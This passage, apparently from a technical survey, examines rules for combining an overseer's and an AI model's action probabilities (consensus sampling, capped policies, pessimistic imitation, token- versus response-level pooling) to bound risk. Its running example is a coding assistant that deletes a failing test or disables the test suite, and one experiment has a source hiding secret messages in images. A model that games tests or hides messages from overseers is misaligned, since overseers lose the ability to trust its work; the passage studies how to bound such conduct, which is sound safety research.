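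The proof of the risk bound is short. In any round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest. Now let U be any set of unsafe responses, and take the s sources with the lowest risk of producing something in U. For each y, the s smallest probabilities average no more than the probabilities from those particular s sources. Adding up over U, the chance that one round outputs something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest sources. There are at most R rounds, so

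P(U) ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest sources)

Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, since the bound holds for every set U.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all responses, which is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. The rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. For one overseer and one model, Z is the overlap. In the coding assistant example, Z = 0.03. With R = 10, the assistant abstains 0.97^10 ≈ 74% of the time and deletes the test in a third of the remaining cases, which is about 8.8% of all cases and within the bound of 10%. With R = 1, it abstains 97% of the time and deletes the test 1% of the time. With R = 100, it abstains 5% of the time and deletes the test 32% of the time.

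If most sources are safe and the safe ones overlap, malicious sources can't force the algorithm to abstain every time. Suppose two of three sources are safe. For each output y, the middle of the three probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe ones. Since g(y) is at least half the middle probability, Z is at least half the safe sources' overlap. An overlap of 20% therefore keeps the probability of abstaining at or below 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10. With only one overseer and one model, there is no safe majority if the model is unsafe, and a model that puts all its probability on actions the overseer never takes can make the algorithm abstain every time.

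Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information a malicious source can hide in the output. They show that the source can do no more than choose one of R samples drawn from the safe sources, or none. A choice among these R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R = 10.

They prove that no rule that always responds can guarantee a risk factor below 1/Z for every possible set U. Linear pooling always responds and keeps deletion at 1%, but this doesn't contradict the result, because it also makes rewriting 49.5 times as probable as the overseer does. That would be a serious failure if rewriting were the hazard. Consensus sampling measures risk against the safer sources, whereas the shared cap measures it against the riskier policy.

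### A test with hidden messages

A model could conceal a message in a picture that looks entirely normal, and earlier work had proved that some such messages are undetectable by inspection. Kalai and colleagues therefore tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two produced ordinary images, and the third hid a secret message in each image. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image 33% of the time by construction. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one:

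| Rounds R | Abstained | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, finding zero unsafe cases is still compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 12% at the 95% confidence level. The test was also easy, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third gave its own image a probability of one, which made that image stand out. Z is one half here, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the observed rates match these within sampling error. The experiment did not test whether separately trained models overlap enough for the method to be useful.

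A second experiment, on strings of 64 random bits, shows that consensus sampling can't remove content that the safe sources also produce often. When the secret was one bit long, the safe sources produced it about half the time by chance, so consensus sampling had little effect. Longer secrets were rarer under the safe sources, and the algorithm suppressed them more strongly.

### Why long texts rarely overlap

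Kalai and colleagues regard small overlap as a crucial limitation, because even harmless models differ slightly in punctuation or word choice, and these differences multiply over a long text. To measure the effect per token, Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of 350 million parameters on separate data and applied the rescaled minimum at each token. On average, the rule could raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.17 (0.228 bits), which compounds to a factor of more than seven million over 100 tokens. This is tolerable for copyright, since a model that never saw a particular 100-token passage would produce it with a probability of about 2^(−322). But if the safe model already does something 1% of the time, a limit of seven million times that probability offers no protection.

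In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) object that combining the models separately at each token ignores the text so far, so a model that has memorized a passage can keep dominating. They instead use geometric pooling and, at each token, shift the weights towards the model that assigned the text so far a lower probability. This cut copying of protected text by a factor of more than 25 in their tests. But it balances the two models only on average and sets no hard limit on any one response.

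Kalai and colleagues suggest restricting the method to short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For the coding assistant, that would mean comparing the probability each policy gives to deleting the test, regardless of which commands it would use. They also suggest having large models give short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the response. The sources would overlap more because they would all target the small model's distribution.

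The method can't help if all the sources are unsafe on a prompt, and its risk bound applies to each prompt separately. It also assumes that harm corresponds to a set of unsafe outputs, which isn't true of some harms, such as bias that shows only across many responses.

### Capping the model and falling back on the overseer

The pointwise minimum gives the model a veto as well as the overseer. An overseer with special standing needs a different rule. The one constructed here caps the model's probability at C times the overseer's, and gives whatever probability is missing back to the overseer's policy:

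c(x) = min{ m(x), C · o(x) } + (1 − Z) · o(x)

Here Z is the sum of min{m(x), C · o(x)} over all actions. A program can apply the rule without computing Z. It draws an action x from the model and accepts it with probability min{1, C · o(x)/m(x)}. If it rejects x, it takes an action drawn from the overseer's policy instead. Vyas and colleagues use the same acceptance test with C = 2^k, but their program keeps drawing from the model until it accepts an action, which amounts to rescaling.

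The risk bound follows from adding up over an event A. The capped part is at most C · o(A), and the fallback contributes (1 − Z) · o(A), so

c(A) ≤ (C + 1 − Z) · o(A)

If o(A) = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the overseer's veto holds exactly. The model can't veto anything, because the more it disagrees with the overseer, the closer the combined policy comes to the overseer's.

The capped part is also at most m(A). If both policies give A at most ε, the combination therefore gives it at most (2 − Z) · ε. The shared cap can fail, but never by more than a factor of two, however little the policies overlap. For the coding assistant with C = 10, the capped probabilities are 0.1 for rewriting, 0.01 for reverting and 0.01 for deletion, so Z = 0.12. The fallback adds 0.88 times the overseer's policy:

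| Cap C | Rewrite | Revert | Delete | Overseer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 97% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 87.2% | 1.9% | 88% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 48.0% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 98 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Deletion exceeds 1% because it can happen either when the model acts or when the overseer does. If C is at least 1, the program can remove this excess for any single action by distributing the missing probability only among actions that the overseer favours more than the model does, in proportion to o(x) − m(x). For C = 10, this gives 10% rewriting, 89% reverting and 1% deletion. Each action's probability then lies between the model's and the overseer's, and the veto still holds. The probability of an event made up of several actions can still exceed the cap, by up to a factor of two. This version needs the overseer's probabilities as numbers even for the fallback, whereas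 in the simpler version a person can take over and act.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap a new policy at a multiple of a safe one in the same way, but then rescale the capped probabilities. For the coding assistant with C = 10, rescaling gives a deletion rate of 8.3%, compared with 1.9% under the fallback. Their method would detect this increase because it estimates the rescaled policy's harm before using the policy. To do so, it reweights records of what happened under the safe policy by how much more or less probable each action would become. It starts with the tightest cap and loosens it until the estimated harm plus a safety margin exceeds the user's tolerance.

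The coding assistant is a hard case for that search because, under the rescaled rule, its deletion rate rises from 1% at the tightest cap to 33% at C = 1, then falls back to 1% at C = 98. With a tolerance of 2%, the search would stop at a cap of about 0.02 and leave the overseer's policy almost unchanged. In a sequence-design experiment, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible, while the method kept the infeasibility rate near the chosen limits. Moderate limits also improved the best designs slightly, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The guarantee is an average over situations, so it doesn't ensure that any particular decision is safe.

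No single value of C works well for long texts. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model assigns each token of an acceptable answer a probability of 0.1 and a trusted guide model assigns it 0.05. The ratio of the model's probability for the whole text to the guide's doubles with each token, so it is about 1,000 after ten tokens and 10^30 after a hundred. They therefore allow a ratio of 2^k per token. Their program tries up to T times and abstains if every attempt fails. This guarantees that a response y of N tokens has a probability of at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y), where G(y) is its probability under the guide.

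The guide model is trained only on texts about the permitted topic and doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a manipulative prompt can't affect the bound. For the same reason, the guide can't be used to check whether a response suits the request. With k = 1 and T = 1, a ten-token shell command can be at most 1,024 times as probable as it is under the guide, which is a useful limit if the guide gives the command a very low probability. For longer texts, the bound is informative only if the guide's probability falls faster with length than the permitted multiple grows.

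### Asking a person when imitations disagree

If the overseer is a person, the program has only an estimate of o, and the cap is only as good as that estimate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) handles this uncertainty with an earlier form of the pessimistic imitator. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person. With the remaining probability, it asks for help.

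The program starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and updates their weights as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step, it counts a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it.

For example, suppose one plausible model of the overseer rewrites 60% of the time, reverts 39% and deletes 1%, while another rewrites 40%, reverts 59% and deletes 1%. The minimums for each action are 40%, 39% and 1%, so the program asks the overseer in the remaining 20% of cases. If the real overseer deletes 1% of the time, the total deletion rate is 1.2%, which equals the fallback rule's bound with C = 1 and Z = 0.8.

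Three of their theorems make the approach useful:

- The sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over all time has a finite expected value, so requests become rarer.
- If w is the initial weight of the true model, that model stays among those the program considers with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
- As long as it does, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

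The last guarantee is too weak to be useful for most realistic risks, because its bound shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the event's original probability and contains a factor of 1/α³. The proofs also require that the list contain a correct model of the person and that someone choose α well without knowing w.

In a toy simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million possible models of the agent it was replacing. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in about 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left. However, the true model was among those it considered, and the clients' tastes never changed.

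Imitation discards any knowledge in the learned model that the person lacks. The capped rule lets the model make an action up to C times as probable as the overseer would, plus the fallback's share. An engineer could combine the two by using the pessimistic imitator's probabilities as o in the cap and leaving the fallback to the real person. The veto and the bound both still hold if the imitator never overestimates the person's probabilities.

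### When doing nothing is harmful

Kalai and colleagues count abstaining as safe. That is reasonable for a failing test, because the bug stays where it was and a programmer can look at it later. But abstaining is not safe for an assistant that has moved half a database to a new server, if stopping there leaves both copies unusable. If the overseer would finish the move and the model would undo it, both give "leave it half done" a probability of zero. A rule that abstains when they disagree would leave it half done, and so would fail even zero preservation.

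*Reliable Consensus Sampling* is a reply to this problem, proposed in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025). It runs the same R rounds but remembers the rejected responses. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s of the responses that came closest to acceptance. From these it outputs the one with the largest total probability under the k − s sources that favour it most. The risk is then at most

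R · (average risk of the safe sources) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the chance that this last step picks something unsafe. The second term is negligible only if R is much larger than 1/Z, and by then the first term may be large.

For the coding assistant with R = 10, the method would delete the test 8.8% of the time, as consensus sampling does, and make a repair whenever consensus sampling abstains. If the policies don't overlap, for example because the overseer would always revert and the model would always delete, every candidate has an acceptance probability of zero. The rule then doesn't favour reverting, so the method can delete the test despite the overseer's veto. The paper assumes a majority of safe sources, which one overseer and one model can't provide.

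In simulations where malicious sources were in the minority, safe sources supplied the final response in 83% of runs under the new method and 20% under consensus sampling, which abstained in 72%. Abstentions count as failures in these figures. By subtraction, malicious sources supplied the response in 17% of runs under the new method and 8% under consensus sampling. As a share of the responses given, however, the new method had fewer from malicious sources, at 17% compared with 28%. If every response from a malicious source does the same harm, consensus sampling is the better choice in these simulations only when an abstention does less than about 13% as much harm.

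The same reasoning applies to the number of rounds, R. In consensus sampling, an accepted response has the same chance of being harmful whichever round it comes from. For the coding assistant this chance is one third, so if a repair has no downside, another round is worthwhile only when abstaining is more than a third as bad as deleting the test. In that case the assistant should keep trying until a response is accepted. Otherwise it should abstain from the start. An intermediate value of R makes sense only to stay within a fixed limit on risk, or as a compromise when nobody knows how bad each outcome is.

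Falling back on the overseer avoids leaving the database half-finished, because the combined policy stops only as often as one of the two policies would. But with C = 10, a human overseer would have to spend time handling 88% of the coding assistant's failures, which leaves little reason to use an assistant. A trusted model could take over instead to save human time, though the fallback would only be as good as that model's judgement.

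Where no overseer can respond in time, a designer can prepare a default action, such as restoring the last backup. If each policy causes a given harm with probability at most ε, and the default causes it with probability δ, then a system that acts on the unscaled minimum and otherwise takes the default causes the harm with probability at most ε + (1 − Z) · δ, where Z is again the overlap. For policies that overlap as little as the coding assistant's, the default adds almost δ to this bound.

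## Mixing by token, by whole response or by episode

A pooling rule combines probabilities over a list of outcomes, which for an AI system can be tokens, whole responses, single actions or entire tasks. The same rule with the same weights can behave very differently depending on which kind of outcome is used.

Suppose a linear pool gives 90% of the weight to an overseer who never does harm and 10% to a model that takes a harmful act with probability 10% at every step of a 100-step task. If the program uses these weights to pick a policy at random before each step, each step is harmful with probability 1%, and the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If it picks once and lets that policy do the whole task, the chance of harm is at most 10%, because harm can happen only when it picks the model.

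| How often the program draws | Tasks with at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| Every step | 63% |
| Every 10 steps | 49% |
| Every 50 steps | 19% |
| Once per task | 10% |

The average number of harmful acts is one per task in every row. Drawing once per task just concentrates them in the tenth of tasks that the model runs, with about ten in each. This is a large improvement if the first harmful act does most of the damage, or if someone stops the task when they see it, but no improvement if every act adds the same damage.

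### What the draw does to the weights

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. Someone who can't see the draw at the start of an episode can still describe the result as step-level mixing, but with weights that change. Let h be the steps so far, and let o(h) and m(h) be the probabilities that each policy would have taken the actions in h. The probability of the next action x is then

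c(x | h) = ( w · o(h) · o(x | h) + (1 − w) · m(h) · m(x | h) ) / ( w · o(h) + (1 − w) · m(h) )

This is a linear pool of the two policies' next actions. The overseer's weight follows the formula from Raiffa's 1968 theorem, which Elkin and Pettigrew apply to forecasters. Here the evidence is the steps taken so far, and a policy gains weight if it gave those steps a higher probability than the other policy did. Chance events in the task, such as a command that fails, don't affect the weights, because their probabilities multiply every term in the formula equally and cancel out.

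In the 100-step task, the overseer's weight starts at 90% and reaches 99.94% after 50 safe steps, while the chance that the next step is harmful falls from 1% to 0.006%. A single harmful act reduces the overseer's weight to zero for the rest of the episode, because the overseer would never have done it. Under step-level mixing, the weight stays at 90% whatever happens.

In the locked repository case, the same formula reduced the influence of an overseer who had made no mistake. Here the weight is only the probability that the draw selected the overseer. Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses the formula in this sense to weight its candidate models of a person.

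The weights depend on the history, so there may be no policy based only on the current situation that behaves like an episode-level mixture. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) explains that even when the situations are known, the actions remain related because they all come from the one policy drawn for the episode.

### Limits on expected cost

Suppose every action has a cost that depends on the situation, and each policy keeps its expected cost per episode at or below d. If J is the expected cost, drawing once per episode gives

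J(c) = w · J(o) + (1 − w) · J(m) ≤ d

The shared-cap proof also applies when the outcomes are whole episodes. It fails for step-level mixing because a policy's measured cost covers only the situations that policy leads to.

For example, suppose an assistant is tidying up a database. The overseer's policy makes a backup and then deletes the old copy. The model's policy makes no backup and keeps the old copy. Neither ever loses data. With equal weights and a draw at each step, the assistant skips the backup half the time and deletes the old copy half the time, so it loses the data in 25% of episodes. (An overseer who checked for a backup before deleting would prevent this, but nothing in the overseer's own record shows whether that check exists.)

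*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that expected reward and cost are typically not linear in the policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) adds that they are neither convex nor concave, so the cost of a step-level mixture can be above or below the average of the two policies' costs. The mixture's cost equals the average if actions never affect which situations come next, as in the 100-step task. There is also an exception for optimal policies. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes are Optimal* proves that if every policy keeps revisiting every situation, choosing at random among optimal policies at each step is also optimal. The database example doesn't meet this condition, since the overseer's policy never reaches the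 situation without a backup.

Work on decision problems with cost limits therefore often relies on a single random draw of a policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls policies chosen this way "mixing policies" and averages over the draw when computing expected cost. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves, for long-run averages in a sensor network, that one draw at the start can achieve the best result the limits allow. If only one limit is binding, the draw needs at most two deterministic policies.

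Step-level mixing can also be rewritten as a single draw at the start, but from many more policies. According to *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023), for any policy that depends only on the situation and the step number, there is a mixture of deterministic policies that visits the same situations and takes the same actions equally often. In the database example, deciding in advance who acts at each of the two steps gives four possible schedules. The one where the model takes the first step and the overseer takes the second loses the data, and nobody had checked it against the limit.

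An engineer who needs a single policy can average the two policies' occupancy measures, as *Provably Learning Nash Policies* does. Each policy's weight in a given situation at a given step is then its original weight times its probability of getting there. If there is no backup, the overseer's weight is zero, so the model acts and the old copy survives. The expected total cost equals that of the episode-level mixture.

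However, the method limits only harm measured as a sum over situations and actions. In the 100-step task, both policies are certain to reach every step, so the weights never change and the chance of at least one harmful act is still 63%. It falls to 10% only if the description of the situation includes whether a harmful act has already happened.

Episode-level mixing also depends on what counts as an episode. If an assistant runs for a year without a restart, a single draw gives the model a 10% chance of controlling the whole year.

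### Geometric pooling at each token

With geometric pooling, the problem comes from rescaling. Suppose the two policies have equal weight, and each begins a response with A half the time and B half the time. After B, they agree completely. After A, there are two possible continuations. The overseer gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.01 and 0.99.

The two distributions for the first token are identical, so pooling token by token gives A half the time. When whole responses are pooled, each of the two responses that start with A gets a weight of √(0.495 · 0.005) ≈ 0.050, for a total of 0.0995, while the weights of those that start with B total 0.5. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.0995/0.5995, or about 17%.

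The two results differ because the policies disagree so strongly after A. The geometric averages of the two continuations add up to only 0.199. Pooling whole responses counts that low total against A, whereas token-level pooling divides by it and so erases it. In general, if Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the totals by which token-level pooling divides at each step of a response y, then

c_response(y) ∝ c_token(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · …

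The response-level pool therefore avoids openings that lead to disagreement, but that isn't always safer. Suppose the coding assistant's first token determines whether it will repair the code or delete the test, and the next token determines which repair. Both policies give deletion a 1% probability at the first token, so token-level pooling keeps it at 1%. If the first token instead determines whether to rewrite the function, and the next determines the choice between reverting and deleting, token-level pooling deletes the test 5.4% of the time. Response-level pooling deletes it 4.8% of the time in both cases.

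In the earlier example of two policies that word a question differently, pooling whole texts cut the rate of asking from 20% to 2.4%. Token-level pooling leaves the rate at 20% if every wording of the question starts with the same token and no command does. A limit measured on token-level output therefore depends on where in the text the decision appears, and a change of format can alter it.

Lowering the temperature can also be done by token or by whole response. Suppose a model starts its response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely endings while B has only one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If this is done at each token, the model picks A 69% of the time. If it is done to whole responses, the model picks A 18% of the time. In tests on mathematics problems, *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that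 methods acting on whole sequences generally produced text with a higher probability per token than low-temperature sampling did.

### Vetoes that leave only bad continuations

Token-level vetoes can make a rare action common. Suppose the model responds to a failing test with a repair half the time and a shell command half the time. Of the commands, 99% delete the test and 1% switch off the whole test suite, which the veto doesn't cover. If the veto blocks deletion only after the assistant has started writing a command, switching off the test suite is the only option left, so the assistant does it in half of all failures. A veto on whole responses raises that rate only from 0.5% to about 1%.

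If two policies share an opening but no continuation of it, token-level geometric pooling can generate the opening and then reach a point where every next token has a pooled probability of zero. Response-level pooling never produces that opening.

Developers meet this problem in grammar-constrained decoding, which forces a model to produce valid code, database queries or JSON (a common data format). The usual method masks every token that would make the text invalid and rescales the probabilities of the others. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four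 digits to be 0.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking leaves out a factor Φ, the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid text without any mask after a given candidate token. The correct next-token probability is proportional to the model's own probability times Φ, so masking is exact only when Φ is the same for every allowed token. Geometric pooling needs a similar factor, the sum of o^w · m^(1−w) over every continuation that could follow the token. In the two-token example, this sum is 0.199 after A and 1 after B.

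The error can be large. When Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, wrote balanced brackets, Nie and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.4% between the masked distribution and the correct one. The model writes a valid string unaided only about once in ten million attempts. On small sets of valid JSON texts, the overlap ranged from 32% to 83%. They also prove that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, even if the language model ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a large class of logic problems.

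Estimates that take less compute help in some cases but not others. In another test on brackets, looking one token ahead reduced the distance from the correct distribution by 14% and slowed generation by less than 1%, but it made some JSON cases worse. An exact calculation, which is possible for such simple grammars, reduced the distance by 97%.

Özgü and colleagues train a small classifier on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict Φ from information that the masking software already keeps about the text so far. On average, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. They compared it with ASAp, which improves its estimate of Φ by removing the probability of openings that earlier samples showed to be invalid (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). ASAp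 ran up to 20 times slower than masking and was, on average, further from the correct distribution.

### Sampling whole responses

A program can sample at the response level without listing all responses. It needs the probability that each policy gives to a finished text, which language models supply.

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. For a veto, the program draws responses from the model until one is acceptable. For geometric pooling, it can draw a response y from the linear pool of whole responses and accept it with probability

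o(y)^w · m(y)^(1−w) / ( w · o(y) + (1 − w) · m(y) )

This ratio never exceeds one, because a weighted geometric average is never larger than the arithmetic average with the same weights. Accepted responses follow the geometric pool exactly, and the average number of attempts is 1/Z, where Z is the total before rescaling. The coding assistant needs about five attempts. But if the two policies agree closely enough that each token's total is 0.95, a 100-token response takes about 170 attempts, and a 1,000-token response takes more than 10^22.

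Reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling, approximates the whole-response pool with a limited amount of computation. The program draws N candidates from the token-level pool, weights each by Z₁ · Z₂ · …, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the two-token example, the share of A falls from 50% to 33% with two candidates and to 19% with ten, close to the correct 17%. The number of candidates needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(target‖proposal), where the proposal is the distribution that supplies the candidates.

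Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the texts are still being written. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for controlling language models. The program keeps a set of unfinished texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Add a token to each text from the token-level pool.
2. Multiply each text's weight by the total Z for that step.
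3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts appear several times and poor ones disappear, and then make the weights equal.

After the second token in the two-token example, the program discards most of the texts that began with A and spends no more computation on them. The corrected diffusion samplers described earlier work the same way.

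A veto on whole responses holds with any number of particles, because a forbidden text gets a weight of zero. If every text has zero weight, the program has to start again or abstain. Other limits proved for the response-level pool hold only approximately when there are few particles, so a test has to use the same number of particles as the deployed system.

### Accuracy and cost

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the correction's effect on constrained generation, using ten particles. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote correct database queries 53.1% of the time without constraints, 55.9% with token masks and 59.7% with masks and reweighting. Reweighting alone made no significant difference when the task was to infer an agent's goal.

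The larger gains came from checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing an unfinished program to see whether it fails. With these checks and sequential Monte Carlo, accuracy rose to 62.0% on database queries and from 8.6% with masks alone to 41.9% on goal inference. The checks seldom added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In three of the four tasks, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as reweighting finished texts did with ten times as many particles. An overseer that relies on a slow test could use the same arrangement.

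Training the model for the grammar avoids the extra sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points over ordinary masked decoding. On two of the three tasks, the trained model matched or beat reweighting and sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text. But training changes the model's policy, so measurements made on the old policy no longer apply.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, pool language models directly. In their first example, they multiply the distributions that GPT-2, an early language model, gives for completing "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Token-level pooling favours "a great guy", since each word is plausible under both prompts. Response-level pooling favours "Carl Sagan". They also scored the same 200 completions under a prompt that asks for a physicist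 and author. Those scores correlated at 0.96 with response-level pooling and 0.09 with token-level pooling.

They then pooled pairs of prompts given to the same model, over whole responses and with ten particles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the combinations they tried:

| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Linear | Geometric | Pointwise minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
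| Sorting words, Llama | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| School mathematics, Phi | 15.4 | 3.9 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| School mathematics, Qwen | 84.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

A linear pool of whole responses can't beat its better member, because its accuracy is the weighted average of theirs. (The small excess in the first two rows comes from approximate sampling.) Gan and Zhu's average of probabilities beat both of its members, which was possible only because they averaged at each token. Geometric pooling and the pointwise minimum do best when both prompts are moderately good at the same questions, and they lose when one prompt is much better. All of these tasks measure correctness, not how often a pool produces a hazard that both members share.

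The difference between token-level and response-level pooling was smaller in these tasks than in the GPT-2 example. When the Phi model sorted words, geometric pooling scored 26.2% at the token level, no better than the better prompt alone. It scored 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo, but the two confidence intervals overlapped. On one JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds alone, 1.9 seconds with token-level pooling, 4.6 seconds with ten particles and 19.5 seconds with 75. Models that divide text into different tokens have to be pooled byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Chan and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to larger models or to reasoning models.

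### Combining tuned models token by token

Most methods for combining several tuned models accept the token-level error in return for speed. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, starts with models that developers have tuned from one reference policy, each for a different reward and all with the same β. By the formula for the KL optimum, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is the geometric pool of the tuned models with the same weights:

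∏ ( π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β) )^wᵢ = π_ref · exp( Σ wᵢ · rᵢ / β )

Rescaling this so that the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one is impossible in practice. Shi and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable response, which doesn't require rescaling. MOD approximates that search greedily by picking, at each step, the token with the highest weighted average of the models' logits.

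Choosing tokens greedily can produce a response with far less weight than the best one when the policies disagree about later tokens. Suppose both policies in the two-token example give A 51% instead of 50%, and B has only one continuation. The greedy method picks A and ends with a response whose weight in the response-level pool is about 0.05, while the response that starts with B has a weight of 0.49.

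In their experiments, MOD did well against other methods that need little computation. With three equally weighted objectives for a helpful assistant, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the tuned models' parameters. Retraining for the combined reward balanced harmlessness with humour better, but it needs a new training run for every set of weights. These comparisons don't show how close MOD's greedy text comes to the response-level optimum. MOD also returns one text per prompt and defines no distribution to sample from, so Shi and colleagues couldn't measure its KL divergence from the reference. They printed example responses instead, which can't reveal a rare harm.

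Later methods work with longer pieces of text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) generates several candidate blocks, keeps the one with the highest weighted value and continues from there. A block can be anything from one token to a whole response, and with whole responses the method is a form of best-of-n. Longer blocks need fewer evaluations. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes two models token by token only at the start of a response. One model then completes several candidates, and a judge scores them for risk. Completing the candidates takes about 69% of the extra time, and the mixing takes 30%. If no candidate passes the judge's threshold, which is rare on the structured attacks in the paper's tests, the program returns the one with the lowest risk score. An overseer who wants a veto would have to make the program abstain instead.

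## Calibration and the choice of weights

Every rule so far takes the overseer's weight as given. One way to set it is to choose the weight that makes the combined probabilities accurate. The usual standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

A forecast about the world is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A combined policy can also be calibrated to the overseer, meaning it takes each action as often as the overseer would. An assistant that reverts the last change 98% of the time is calibrated to an overseer who does the same, whether or not reverting is the right repair.

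An assistant with accurate beliefs can still choose poorly if it takes each action as often as it believes that action is right. Suppose it assigns a calibrated probability of 70% to rewriting being the right repair and 30% to reverting. If it always rewrites, it is right 70% of the time. If it rewrites 70% of the time and reverts 30%, it is right only 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 58% of the time.

### Two forecasters and one bug

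Suppose that exactly one of the two repairs removes a bug, and that each is equally likely at the start to be the right one. The overseer and the model each get a signal about which repair is right, and each signal is correct 80% of the time. If either of them sees a signal for rewriting, it should be 80% sure that rewriting is the right repair.

When the overseer and the model both assign 80% to rewriting, the correct combined probability depends on where their signals came from. If the signals are independent, both point to rewriting with probability 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 when rewriting is right, and 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 when it is wrong. Rewriting is then right in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the cases where both point to it. If both saw the same signal, such as the same error message, the second report adds no information, and rewriting is right in 80% of cases.

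| | Independent signals | Same signal |
|---|---|---|
| How often rewriting is right | 94% | 80% |
| Linear pooling | 80% | 80% |
| Geometric pooling | 80% | 80% |
| Multiplicative pooling | 94% | 94% |

Linear and geometric pooling are underconfident when the signals are independent, and multiplicative pooling is overconfident when they are the same.

Most real cases lie between fully shared and fully independent evidence. Suppose the two see the same error message half the time and independent signals otherwise, and nobody records which. When both point to rewriting, the odds that rewriting is right are 0.72 to 0.12, or 86%. A product of powers gives 86% if each party's probabilities have an exponent of about 0.65. The two exponents then add up to 1.29, compared with 1 in geometric pooling and 2 in multiplicative pooling. The sum of the exponents thus reflects how much separate evidence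 the parties have, and their relative size reflects how much each party's evidence counts.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The underconfidence of linear pooling is general. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too far from 0% and 100%.

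A few lines of algebra show why in the case of two forecasters and a yes-or-no event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p₁ and p₂ be the forecasts, and let q = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂. E stands for the average over all cases.

1. Because p₁ is calibrated, y averages p₁ among the cases with that forecast, so E[y · p₁] = E[p₁²]. The same holds for p₂.
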